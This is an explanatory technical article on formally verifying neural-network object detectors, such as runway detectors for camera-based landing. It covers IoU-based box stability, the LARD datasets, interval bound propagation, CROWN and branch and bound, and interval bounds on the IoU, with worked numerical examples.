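# Formal verification of object detectors with interval bound propagation, and what certified guarantees on IoU can and cannot promise

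## Object detectors, the IoU score and the runway detection task

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns rectangles around the objects in it, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "runway". Engineers mostly judge detectors by testing them on labelled images. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, including variants of an image that nobody will ever test. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and since 2024 several groups have extended them to detectors. Many of these groups build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in a network as the input varies. The requirement they try to prove concerns intersection over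 union (IoU), the usual score for how well a predicted rectangle matches the true one. A recurring application is an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway as it lands.

### What a detector outputs

A bounding box has sides parallel to the image edges, so two opposite corners, (z0, z1) and (z2, z3), define it. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector as a function from an image to a list of k candidates. Each candidate consists of four corner coordinates and an "objectness" score, the network's estimate of the probability that the box contains an object. A detector for several kinds of object also outputs a score for each class.

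The simplest network outputs four numbers, the corner coordinates of one box, instead of a list. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ran their experiments on such networks. Their runway network has three convolutional layers, two hidden fully connected layers and four outputs. It has no objectness score, so it returns a box even for a picture with no runway. Existing verification tools can handle this kind of network, which explains its popularity in this field. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) point out in *IoUCert* that regressing a single set of coordinates performs badly, but that most earlier verification work relied on it.

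Practical detectors predict many boxes and discard most of them. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), the paper behind the YOLO family, the network divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts several boxes, each with a confidence that the paper defines as the probability of an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted and the true box. The confidence is therefore partly the network's own estimate of the IoU, and it can be wrong like any other output.

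*SSD* (2015) describes another detector of the same generation, which starts from preset reference rectangles of various sizes and shapes, now generally known as anchor boxes. For each anchor the network outputs class scores and four offsets, and a fixed formula turns the offsets into a box. In the version that Brückner and colleagues verify, an anchor with centre p_x and width p_w gives

centre = p_x + a · o_x · p_w  and  width = p_w · exp(b · o_w),

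where o_x and o_w are the offsets and a and b are preset constants; the vertical direction works the same way. With b = 0.2, for example, an offset of 1 stretches a 40-pixel anchor to about 49 pixels. The exponential keeps the width positive, but it also puts a nonlinear step between the network and the box, and a verifier has to deal with that step.

The standard SSD network produces 8,732 boxes for every image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). Many of these boxes cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting lower-scoring boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeating this on the remaining boxes.

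Brückner and colleagues simplify this step. They consider only images with a single object and, instead of running NMS, keep the box with the highest confidence if that confidence exceeds a threshold. They argue that this loses no generality because NMS always keeps the top box. But NMS can keep other boxes too. Suppose it leaves a good box on the runway and a stray one on a motorway. The full detector fails by their definition, which requires exactly one box, while the simplified detector succeeds. A proof about the top box therefore does not rule out stray boxes, a possibility their case analysis allows.

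Brückner and colleagues verify SSD and small variants of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but newer detectors are designed differently. According to the survey table in *YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv2 introduced anchor boxes to the YOLO family, and YOLOv10 removed NMS in 2024. The current model, which its developers describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), offers both an output that needs no NMS and a conventional one for users who want the highest accuracy. Brückner and colleagues say that attention layers and anchor-free outputs are still very hard to handle with current verifiers.

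### Intersection over union

The IoU of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(b, b′) = area(b ∩ b′) / (area(b) + area(b′) − area(b ∩ b′)).

The subtraction in the denominator avoids counting the shared area twice. The shared rectangle runs from the larger of the two left edges to the smaller of the two right edges, and from the larger bottom edge to the smaller top edge. If this puts the left edge past the right edge, or the bottom edge above the top edge, the boxes do not overlap and the IoU is 0. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

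The ground-truth box is the labelled box that tightly encloses the real object. If it has corners (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the predicted box has corners (2, 2) and (5, 4), their areas are 9 and 6. They overlap in the unit square between (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the IoU is 1 / (9 + 6 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. Cohen and colleagues use an example with the same areas. By the common convention that a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5, this prediction is a clear miss, even though the boxes overlap.

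### From stable labels to stable boxes

Verifiers usually prove local robustness for a classifier. In *Introducing DECOMON*, a talk on a verification library, Ducoffe (2025) argues that a model's judgement should not flip when an image changes slightly, because a human's does not. Local robustness is defined for one image x0 and a perturbation set Ω(x0), which contains all the altered versions of x0 that the proof has to cover. White noise of size ε lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel value, and a contrast change multiplies them all by the same factor. On a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, white noise has 196,608 independent values, while a brightness change has one.

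Let f_c be the classifier's score for the correct class c. The classifier is robust on Ω(x0) if

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in Ω(x0) and every other class j.

Each condition is linear in the outputs, so a verifier that can compute a lower bound on the difference between two scores, as bound-propagation tools do, can check it directly. In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) state the same task in negative form. They define the bad outputs, and the verifier must show that no input in the set leads to one.

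When a network outputs a box instead of a label, the condition to verify is no longer linear. Cohen and colleagues list three difficulties with the IoU: it depends on several inputs at once, it is neither convex nor concave, and it is not piecewise linear. The second can be seen by shifting a 10 × 10 box sideways by s pixels from an identical ground-truth box. For shifts of up to 10 pixels, the IoU is (10 − |s|) / (10 + |s|). It is 1 at a shift of 0 and 0 at a shift of 10, but at a shift of 5 it is 1/3, which is below their average of 1/2, so the function is not concave. It is also not convex, because shifts of −5 and +5 both give 1/3 while the midpoint between them gives 1. Techniques that require a function to be convex or concave throughout therefore do not apply.

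A slight darkening of the image may move every candidate box a little, and it may also change which candidate ranks first or how many survive NMS. Elboher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: misdetection, where the detector misses a real object; misclassification, where no well-placed box carries the right label; and overdetection, where a box appears with no object behind it. In their formal definition, misdetection occurs when the detector outputs fewer boxes than there are objects, or when some ground-truth box has an IoU below the threshold with every predicted box.

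Cohen and colleagues settle on a narrower property, box stability. Write b1(x) for the candidate with the highest objectness on image x, and b_gt for the ground-truth box. The detector is stable on Ω(x0) with threshold t if

min over x in Ω(x0) of IoU(b1(x), b_gt) ≥ t.

The definition compares the predicted box with the true box, not with the detector's original prediction, so a detector that is consistently wrong does not pass. It also keeps b_gt fixed, which assumes that the perturbation does not move the runway within the image. This assumption is reasonable for noise or brightness changes but false for camera shake. The property does not cover class labels or stray boxes. Brückner and colleagues also require the top box to have the correct class and a sufficient class score.

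### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier takes a network, a perturbation set and a property such as box stability, and returns a verdict. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input in the set that violates it. A certificate is worth having only if the verifier is sound, but a sound verifier can be incomplete.

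Most verifiers compute limits that are certain to enclose the worst IoU, rather than its exact value, and compare those limits with the threshold t. Suppose t = 0.5. If the IoU must lie between 0.6 and 0.9 for every image in the set, the property is proved. If it must lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the property is refuted. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.8, the verdict is unknown. Brückner and colleagues label these outcomes ROBUST, NONROBUST and UNKNOWN. An unknown verdict may mean either that the network is fragile or just that the limits are loose. A complete verifier resolves such cases by splitting them into smaller ones, though in practice it can run out of time before it finishes.

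A single counterexample image is enough to disprove a robustness property. In one example from Brückner and colleagues, a YOLOv3 model places its box on a runway with an IoU of 0.89, and a permitted perturbation lowers the IoU to 0.11. Adversarial attacks use heuristics to search for such images, which takes little computation, and Ducoffe notes that finding a counterexample is the easier task. But failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

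### Landing by camera

Airliners can already land themselves, but the existing method depends on equipment that is expensive to install and maintain, and it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so it is used only in bad weather. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) give these drawbacks as reasons to use cameras. They have in mind future flights with one pilot, who may be too busy during the final approach to do everything alone.

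*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage landing system inspired by a design from the company Daedalean. First, a detector draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The system then crops the image around that box, and a second network locates the runway's four corners and certain contour lines in the crop. The final stage, which can use ordinary geometry without machine learning, computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) from these points. Box stability concerns only the detector, and researchers have mostly verified the corner-finding network separately. However, the detector's box affects the later stages, because they have no access to a corner that falls outside the crop.

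Most of the runway experiments use data from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset that Ducoffe and colleagues published in 2023. They defined an approach cone, the range of distances, angles and aircraft attitudes that occur in a normal landing, and rendered views from inside it with Google Earth Studio. They also added hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. The task is deliberately easy in some respects, with only one runway to find, nothing hiding it, and clear daylight. Bougacha and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original, released a much larger version in 2026.

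| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14,433 for training; 2,221 synthetic and 103 real for testing | about 110,000, all synthetic |
| Sources | Google Earth Studio, landing videos | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Synthetic image size | 2448 × 2648 pixels | 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 for synthetic tests | 260, split about equally between training and testing |
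| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point on the runway | 280 m to 6 km from the start of the runway |
| Runways to detect | one per image | one or more per image |

The original collection also grew between these two papers. The catalogue entry for a later release, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2024), lists over 17,000 synthetic images and more than 1,800 real ones.

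The labels in LARD are the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners, and the ground-truth box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. From the air, a runway looks like a tapering, often slanted strip, and in most images it covers between 20 and 80 per cent of its box. A runway that leans left and its mirror image that leans right can have the same box, in which case any predicted box gets the same IoU for both.

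The newer version of LARD responds to faults in the old one. Bougacha and colleagues judged that the original sampling of aircraft positions produced unrealistic approaches. They also point out that LARD had covered only single-runway scenes, although airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. Their labels now mark whether the aircraft is inside each runway's approach cone or in a margin just outside it. The dataset is still limited to good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot render anything else.

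Their benchmark also illustrates how much a detector's score depends on the IoU threshold. They trained a YOLOv8 detector and tested it on airports that were not in its training data. They scored it by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector finds more runways and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 0.967 when a detection needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, and 0.812 when it needed 0.75.

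Verification experiments use far smaller images than those in either version. Cohen and colleagues shrink theirs to 256 × 256 pixels, which reduces a runway box 25 pixels wide in the original LARD image to a width of two or three pixels. Brückner and colleagues use 128 × 128 and 64 × 64 images, and for their YOLOv3 models they crop the images so that the runway measures at least ten pixels.

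## Theory: propagating bounds through a network

No computer can run a detector on every image in a perturbation set. Even if each of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image could take only two levels, there would be 2^196,608 images to try. A verifier instead runs the network once on the whole set. It starts with a simple shape that contains every permitted image, such as a list of intervals, and at each layer it computes a new shape that is certain to contain every value the layer can produce. The final shape contains every possible output, so if the whole shape meets the requirement, the network does too. It usually also contains some impossible outputs, which can leave the verdict unknown.

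This is abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for ordinary software. Urban (2024), in the university lecture *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, credits the 2018 system AI2 with first applying it to neural networks. The technique suits trained feed-forward networks well because they are short programs without loops, made up of weighted sums and a few simple functions.

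### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's activations is to give each neuron a lower and an upper limit, ignoring how neurons vary together. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these limits through the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applied IBP to image classifiers. IBP needs only two rules for a network of affine layers and ReLUs.

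An affine layer computes Wx + b, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. If the inputs lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r (half the widths), then the outputs lie in intervals with

centre μ′ = Wμ + b  and  radius r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight swaps the ends of an interval, since the largest input now gives the smallest output, but it widens the result as much as a positive weight of the same size. Take inputs in [0, 2] and [1, 3], and let the output be twice the first, minus the second, plus 1. The centres are 1 and 2 and both radii are 1, so the output has centre 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and radius 2 + 1 = 3. It lies in [−2, 4].

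The ReLU function, max(0, z), replaces negative values with 0. It never decreases as z grows, so the verifier applies it to the two ends of the interval, and [−2, 4] becomes [0, 4]. The same method works for any increasing function, including the exponential that turns SSD's offsets into box widths.

According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network. It requires the least computation of the methods here, but it also gives the loosest bounds on networks that weren't trained with verification in mind.

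### The dependency problem

Each IBP rule is exact for one neuron if the neuron's inputs can vary independently within their intervals. In a network they usually can't, because they all depend on the same image.

Let x lie in [−1, 1], let h1 = x + 2 and h2 = x + 1, and let the output be h1 − h2. The output is 1 for every x. IBP gives [1, 3] for h1 and [0, 2] for h2. (A ReLU on either would change nothing, since neither is ever negative.) It then subtracts the highest h2 from the lowest h1, and the lowest h2 from the highest h1, to get [−1, 3] for the output. No input produces an output of −1, because h1 equals 1 only when x is −1 and h2 equals 2 only when x is 1.

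In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues call this by its established name, the dependency problem, and show how it can make a proof fail. Their toy network computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance and angle of approach, and the steering angle must stay below 20. The true output range is [6, 16], so the network is safe, but IBP can't prove it because the interval it returns, [0, 22], includes values above 20.

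One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the first example, a verifier that stores h1 as "x + 2" and h2 as "x + 1" computes the exact difference, (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1.

In a real network, the overestimates compound because every layer combines many neurons that depend on the same pixels. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, note that IBP's bounds often become too wide to be useful on deep networks.

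Training can tighten these bounds. Gowal and colleagues made them fairly tight by adding IBP's worst-case output to the quantity that training minimises. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of test images without a robustness proof fell to 8.05 per cent, from a previous best of 19.32. They checked these networks with an exact solver rather than IBP, so the gain does not depend on using the same method for training and verification. Ducoffe outlines an equivalent for networks that output numbers, such as box coordinates, in which training penalises the network whenever its computed bounds fall outside a permitted range.

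### Linear relaxation

Formulas pass through affine layers without error, because the verifier only has to substitute and collect terms. ReLUs are harder. Suppose the verifier has bounded the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so it is linear in both cases. But if l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph has a kink inside the interval, so no single linear formula describes it there.

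Linear relaxation encloses the kinked graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),  with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the kink, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which picks α separately for each neuron. It sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lines. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, it builds the lines from tangents and chords. DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) treats ReLUs in almost the same way.

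The following example combines these steps in a small network from Urban's lecture, with the neurons renamed. Its inputs p and q each lie in [0, 1].

a1 = p + q + 4  and  a2 = 0.5p + 0.5q + 3

a3 = 2a1 + 3a2  and  a4 = a1 − a2

a5 = a3 − a4 − 14  and  a6 = 0.5a3 − 1.5a4 − 8

y = 0.5a5 − 2 ReLU(a6) + 1

Only the ReLU on a6 matters, because the inputs to the other ReLUs are never negative. Substituting gives a6 = p + q − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], and y = 1.5(p + q) + 2 − 2 ReLU(p + q − 1). The true range of y is 2 to 3.5, with the maximum where p + q = 1.

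### Back-substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly start from the output and work backwards. To find a lower limit for y, the verifier looks at the sign in front of each ReLU. Here it is negative, so y is smallest when ReLU(a6) is largest, and the verifier substitutes the upper line, 0.5a6 + 0.5. That leaves

y ≥ 0.5a5 − a6.

Next it replaces a5 and a6 with their formulas. The a3 terms cancel, leaving y ≥ a4 + 1. Two more substitutions give y ≥ 0.5p + 0.5q + 2. The right-hand side has a minimum of 2, at p = q = 0, and this lower limit is exact. IBP cannot use such cancellations because it has only separate intervals for a5 and a6 when it reaches y.

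The last step is easy in networks of any size. Once the bound is a linear function of the inputs, the verifier sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the function smallest.

The verifier uses the lower line, αa6, to compute the upper limit. The interval [−1, 1] is symmetrical, so α = 0 and α = 1 leave equal areas, and Urban takes 0. This gives y ≤ 1.5p + 1.5q + 2, whose largest value is 5, well above the true maximum of 3.5. With a slope of 0.75, the p and q terms cancel and the bound is exactly 3.5. So the slope with the smallest area does not always give the best final bound. A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps on the final bound. It can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

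All of this assumes the verifier already knows l and u for each unstable ReLU. CROWN finds them by treating each hidden layer as the output in turn and running back-substitution from there. For m layers of n neurons each, the computation grows as m²n³. In 2018, Zhang, Weng and colleagues reported that each certificate took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

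As a compromise, CROWN-IBP takes the limits for the hidden layers from IBP and uses back-substitution only for the final outputs (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*). The backward part then takes about as much computation as one forward pass per output, which suits a detector that outputs just four coordinates. However, loose hidden limits push the relaxation lines further apart. In the example, IBP places a6 in [−4, 4] instead of [−1, 1], and the lower limit on y drops from 2 to −1.

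| Method | Cost | Limits on y (true range 2 to 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | about two forward passes | −7 to 6 |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP plus about one forward pass per output | −1 to 5 |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, with α = 0 | back-substitution from every layer | 2 to 5 |
| α-CROWN | CROWN repeated for each adjustment of the slopes | 2 to 3.5 |
| Branch and bound | one bounding run per case, and the number of cases can double with every split | 2 to 3.5 |

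This ranking usually holds, but not always. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained networks with IBP and then verified the same networks by both methods. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, IBP failed to verify 10.68 per cent of the images and CROWN failed on 65.26 per cent. One reason is that a lower line with slope 1 allows negative values, which a ReLU never outputs and which IBP excludes. Both sets of limits are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one for each neuron.

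### Branch and bound

A tighter relaxation of an unstable ReLU uses both of the lines z and 0 as lower bounds. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the graph. Back-substitution can use only one lower line at a time, while a linear programming solver can use both. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that such solvers need a lot of computation on large networks and are hard to run on graphics processors. The triangle is still an overestimate, and some true properties remain unproved under any relaxation that handles ReLUs one by one.

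Branch and bound removes the overestimate by splitting into cases. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and separates the inputs that make z negative from those that make it zero or positive, so that the ReLU is linear in each case. It bounds both cases, drops any it can prove, and splits the rest on another ReLU. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, nothing remains to relax, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. However, k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

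In the example, one split is enough. If p + q is at most 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1.5(p + q) + 2. If p + q is at least 1, y = 4 − 0.5(p + q). The maximum of y is 3.5 in both cases.

Plain back-substitution would miss this, however. It lets p and q range over their full intervals in both cases, because it has no place for the extra condition "p + q is at most 1", and it returns 5 again for the first case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues solve this with a multiplier. In the first case 1 − (p + q) is never negative, so adding β times this amount to the upper bound keeps it valid for any β of at least 0:

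y ≤ 1.5(p + q) + 2 + β(1 − (p + q)).

With β = 1.5 the right-hand side is 3.5 for all p and q. The method, β-CROWN, uses gradient steps to tune one such multiplier for each split. It runs on graphics processors and, in the paper's tests, was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. If time runs out, the worst bound over the cases still open is sound, but it may be too loose to settle the question.

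A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Wang, Pei and colleagues halve an input interval, run the analysis on each half and take the union of the results. In their steering example, halving the angle's interval once shrinks IBP's output from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. They prove that repeated halving can make the error arbitrarily small. Their tool, ReluVal, combines halving with formulas, and on aircraft collision-avoidance networks it ran on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact solver. Those networks have only five inputs, whereas an image has hundreds of thousands, so halving every pixel's interval even once produces far too many pieces to analyze. Input splitting is therefore practical for images only if the perturbation set has very few free parameters.

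### Brightness and contrast as one free number

Brightness and contrast changes have exactly this property. Let x0 be the original image. Every image in either perturbation set has the form

x = x0 + αd,

where α is a single number in an interval and d is a fixed direction. (This α has nothing to do with the slope of a relaxation line.) For brightness, d has a 1 for every pixel value. For contrast, d is x0 itself, so that x = (1 + α)x0. Cohen and colleagues write the contrast set as x0 × α, with α running from 0 up to at most 0.2. Taken literally, that would include a completely black image, so they presumably mean 1 + α.

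The formula for x is an affine layer with one input, α, and one output per pixel value. Placing this layer in front of the detector gives a network whose only input is α, and any method described above can bound its outputs. A second input would allow brightness and contrast to vary together.

Each first-layer filter in the runway network that Cohen and colleagues verified covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. Suppose 14 of a filter's weights are 0.1 and 13 are −0.1. If every pixel value can change independently by up to ε, the filter's output changes most when the values with positive weights move one way and those with negative weights move the other, giving a change of 27 × 0.1ε = 2.7ε. If all the values must rise or fall by the same amount, the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, and the output changes by at most 0.1ε.

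The saving depends on keeping track of α. Plain IBP applied to the extended network computes an interval for each pixel and treats the pixels as independent, so its bounds for a brightness change of up to ε are the same as for white noise of size ε. To keep track of α, the verifier must either merge the extra layer with the detector's first layer, which is exact because both are affine, or use linear bounds expressed in terms of α. Even after merging, the dependency problem returns in IBP from the next layer on.

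A single free number helps in two more ways. First, a verifier can carry linear bounds forwards through the network with little computation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes this forward mode, in which each neuron keeps a lower and an upper formula in terms of the network's inputs. Besides a constant, each formula has 196,608 coefficients for white noise on a 256 × 256 image, but only one for brightness. Second, input splitting becomes practical, since cutting the range of α into a hundred pieces requires only a hundred runs.

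Le and colleagues measured the effect of such an encoding when verifying a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. In that setting, an error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the symbols by the same angle. Describing this shared rotation with two numbers, instead of a separate interval for every coordinate, lowered the median certified error by up to 41 per cent. At the largest rotation they tested, 10 degrees, the number of cases they could certify rose from 19 to 192, with the same training method for both encodings.

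These sets are easier partly because they are far smaller. The brightness set is a line segment in a space of 196,608 dimensions, while white noise fills a box around the image. Every brightness change of up to ε lies inside the white-noise box of size ε, so a proof for the noise also covers the brightness change. But a brightness proof does not cover an image in which a single pixel differs. A large certified brightness range and a small certified noise level are therefore not comparable as measures of robustness.

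### What the tools hand on

Cohen and colleagues verify a detector in two steps. An existing tool first bounds the network's output with an interval for each of the four box coordinates. A separate procedure then computes the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals can have. They name three tools for the first step (auto_LiRPA, DECOMON and ERAN) and use auto_LiRPA in their experiments.

Xu, Shi and colleagues built auto_LiRPA, a library that takes a neural network written in PyTorch and derives the bounds automatically. Earlier implementations of linear relaxation each worked for one kind of network, and extending them required new derivations by hand. The library offers IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, among other methods. For each coordinate, it computes a lower and an upper linear function of the input, then converts them into an interval. Cohen and colleagues wrote the brightness and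 contrast sets for it themselves.

DECOMON is an open-source tool from Airbus for Keras models. According to Ducoffe's 2025 talk, it offers IBP, a forward mode with linear bounds, a hybrid of these, and CROWN. The user can compute CROWN's limits for the hidden layers with one of the forward methods, which is faster, or with repeated back-substitution, which is tighter. The version she presented runs on Keras 3, and stable runway detection is among the properties she lists for it. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, implements DeepPoly and related methods, and like the other two tools it returns an interval per coordinate. A 2019 paper had already used ERAN for brightness and contrast changes, but Cohen and colleagues could not find the code.

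A complete verifier takes a property, normally a linear one, and checks whether it holds instead of returning an interval. "The left edge of the box never goes beyond pixel 40" is a linear property, but a minimum IoU is not and needs extra work. A user can close in on the true range of a coordinate by repeating the check with different limits.

The leading tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to auto_LiRPA. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of seven tools, and it had also won in 2021. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so an unsound tool has little chance of winning. Its developers say alpha-beta-CROWN handles structures including convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers,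 and nonlinear functions including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions. Engineers can also use it from MATLAB through an interface introduced in the first 2026 release, which MathWorks demonstrates in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Venus is another exact verifier. SAIL (2020), the research group at Imperial College London that develops it, describes it as a solver based on mixed-integer linear programming. Each unstable ReLU gets a binary variable that records whether its input is above or below zero, and a general-purpose optimiser searches over the combinations. The optimiser can also minimise and maximise a box coordinate directly, which gives its exact range if the search finishes. Venus took part in the first competition in 2020. The seven tools ranked in 2025 did not include Venus, ERAN or DECOMON, so no recent result compares them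 with alpha-beta-CROWN on equal terms.

Lists of supported operators have gaps. Le and colleagues found in 2026 that existing tools could not handle PReLU, a ReLU that lets negative values through with a learned slope, and that α-CROWN had no built-in support for transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image inside a network. They derived a relaxation for PReLU. They replaced the transposed convolutions with a simpler pair of operations and retrained, so the network they verified differed slightly from the original. Support for an operator also doesn't guarantee useful bounds. For example, the list for alpha-beta-CROWN includes transformers, but Brückner and colleagues report difficulty with attention layers, the core of a transformer.

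Even exact intervals don't record how a box's coordinates depend on each other. Suppose a change in brightness shifts a predicted box sideways by up to 2 pixels without changing its width, so that the left edge is at 10 + s and the right edge at 20 + s, with s in [−2, 2]. The exact intervals are [8, 12] for the left edge and [18, 22] for the right. They allow boxes from 6 to 14 pixels wide, although every box the network outputs is 10 pixels wide. This is the dependency problem again, now between the box's coordinates, and a better verifier in the first step cannot remove it as long as it passes on one interval per coordinate.

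## Theory: bounding the IoU over a set of predicted boxes

Once a verifier has returned an interval for each corner coordinate, finding the lowest IoU no longer involves the neural network. Cohen and colleagues published two ways to find this minimum in 2024, as parts of a method called IBP IoU. A later version, which Brückner and colleagues cite as VerifIoU, appeared at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2025. The "IBP" in the original name refers to the IoU calculation, not to the method that bounds the coordinates.

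### Why four intervals are enough for a proof

Let the interval for coordinate z_i run from l_i to u_i, and call the set of all boxes with coordinates in these four intervals the interval set. For a detector that outputs one box, the method rests on a short theorem:

If the verifier is sound and every box in the interval set has an IoU of at least t with the ground-truth box, the detector has box stability with threshold t.

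Because the verifier is sound, the box that the detector predicts for any image in the perturbation set lies in the interval set, so its IoU is at least t. This proof does not use the network's structure, so engineers can switch to a tighter verifier without changing the IoU calculation.

The converse is false, since a detector can be stable even if some box in the interval set falls below t. In the earlier example of a 10-pixel-wide box shifted sideways, suppose that the ground-truth box runs from 10 to 20, the shift can reach 3 pixels in either direction, and the top and bottom edges are always correct. The worst boxes the network outputs are shifted by the full 3 pixels and have an IoU of 7/13, or 0.54, so the detector is stable at t = 0.5. But the exact intervals, [7, 13] for the left edge and [17, 23] for the right, also contain a box from 13 to 17. The network never outputs that box,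 but its IoU is only 0.4, so the verdict is unknown.

Input splitting can fix this. Suppose the shift increases steadily with brightness and is 0 for the original image. If the verifier splits the brightness range at the original image's brightness, one half has shifts from 0 to 3 pixels, with intervals [10, 13] and [20, 23]. The lowest IoU is now 7/13, for the box from 13 to 23, which the network does output. The other half is symmetric, with the same lowest IoU, so one split is enough to prove the property.

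If the highest IoU in the interval set is below t, every image in the perturbation set fails, which refutes stability. However, the perturbation set normally includes the original image, and experimenters usually pick images that the detector gets right. In that case, at least one box in the interval set has an IoU of t or more, so a sound upper limit can't refute stability for the whole set. The upper limit can become useful after the perturbation set is split, because some of the pieces no longer contain the original image.

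### Vanilla_IoU: interval arithmetic one operation at a time

The IoU formula uses only minimum, maximum, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and interval arithmetic has a rule for each. Cohen and colleagues apply these rules in turn and use the result, which they call Vanilla_IoU, as their baseline.

Two particular boxes make the derivation easier to follow. The inner box has every edge as far in as its interval allows, so its corners are (u0, u1) and (l2, l3). The outer box has every edge as far out as possible, with corners (l0, l1) and (u2, u3). Every other box in the interval set contains the inner box and lies inside the outer one. The area of the predicted box therefore lies between

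a_min = max(l2 − u0, 0) · max(l3 − u1, 0)  and  a_max = max(u2 − l0, 0) · max(u3 − l1, 0).

The maximum with 0 matters because a network that outputs four unrestricted numbers can put a box's right edge to the left of its left edge and its top edge below its bottom edge. The width and height are then both negative, so without the maximum their product would give an invalid box a positive area.

The area shared with the ground-truth box also grows as the predicted box grows, so it lies between s_min, its value for the inner box, and s_max, its value for the outer box.

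Let A be the area of the ground-truth box. The union is A plus the predicted area minus the shared area. To find the largest result of a subtraction, the interval rule takes the largest first term and the smallest second term, so the union is at most A + a_max − s_min. In the same way, it is at least A + a_min − s_max. For the IoU, the verifier divides the smallest shared area by the largest union, and vice versa:

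lower limit = s_min / (A + a_max − s_min)

upper limit = s_max / (A + a_min − s_max).

IoU never exceeds 1, so the verifier can cap the upper bound at 1. It must do so when the bound's denominator is 0, which happens if the inner box has no area and the outer box contains the whole ground-truth box.

Suppose the ground-truth box has corners (10, 10) and (50, 30), and each predicted coordinate lies within 2 pixels of the correct value. The left and bottom edges are then in [8, 12], the right edge in [48, 52] and the top edge in [28, 32].

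- The ground-truth box is 40 by 20 pixels, so A = 800.
- The inner box is 36 by 16 pixels and lies inside the ground truth, so a_min = s_min = 576.
- The outer box is 44 by 24 pixels and contains the ground truth, so a_max = 1056 and s_max = 800.

The lower limit is 576 / (800 + 1056 − 576) = 576/1280 = 0.45, which is below the threshold t = 0.5, so Vanilla_IoU cannot certify this detector. The upper limit is 800/576, or about 1.39 before capping.

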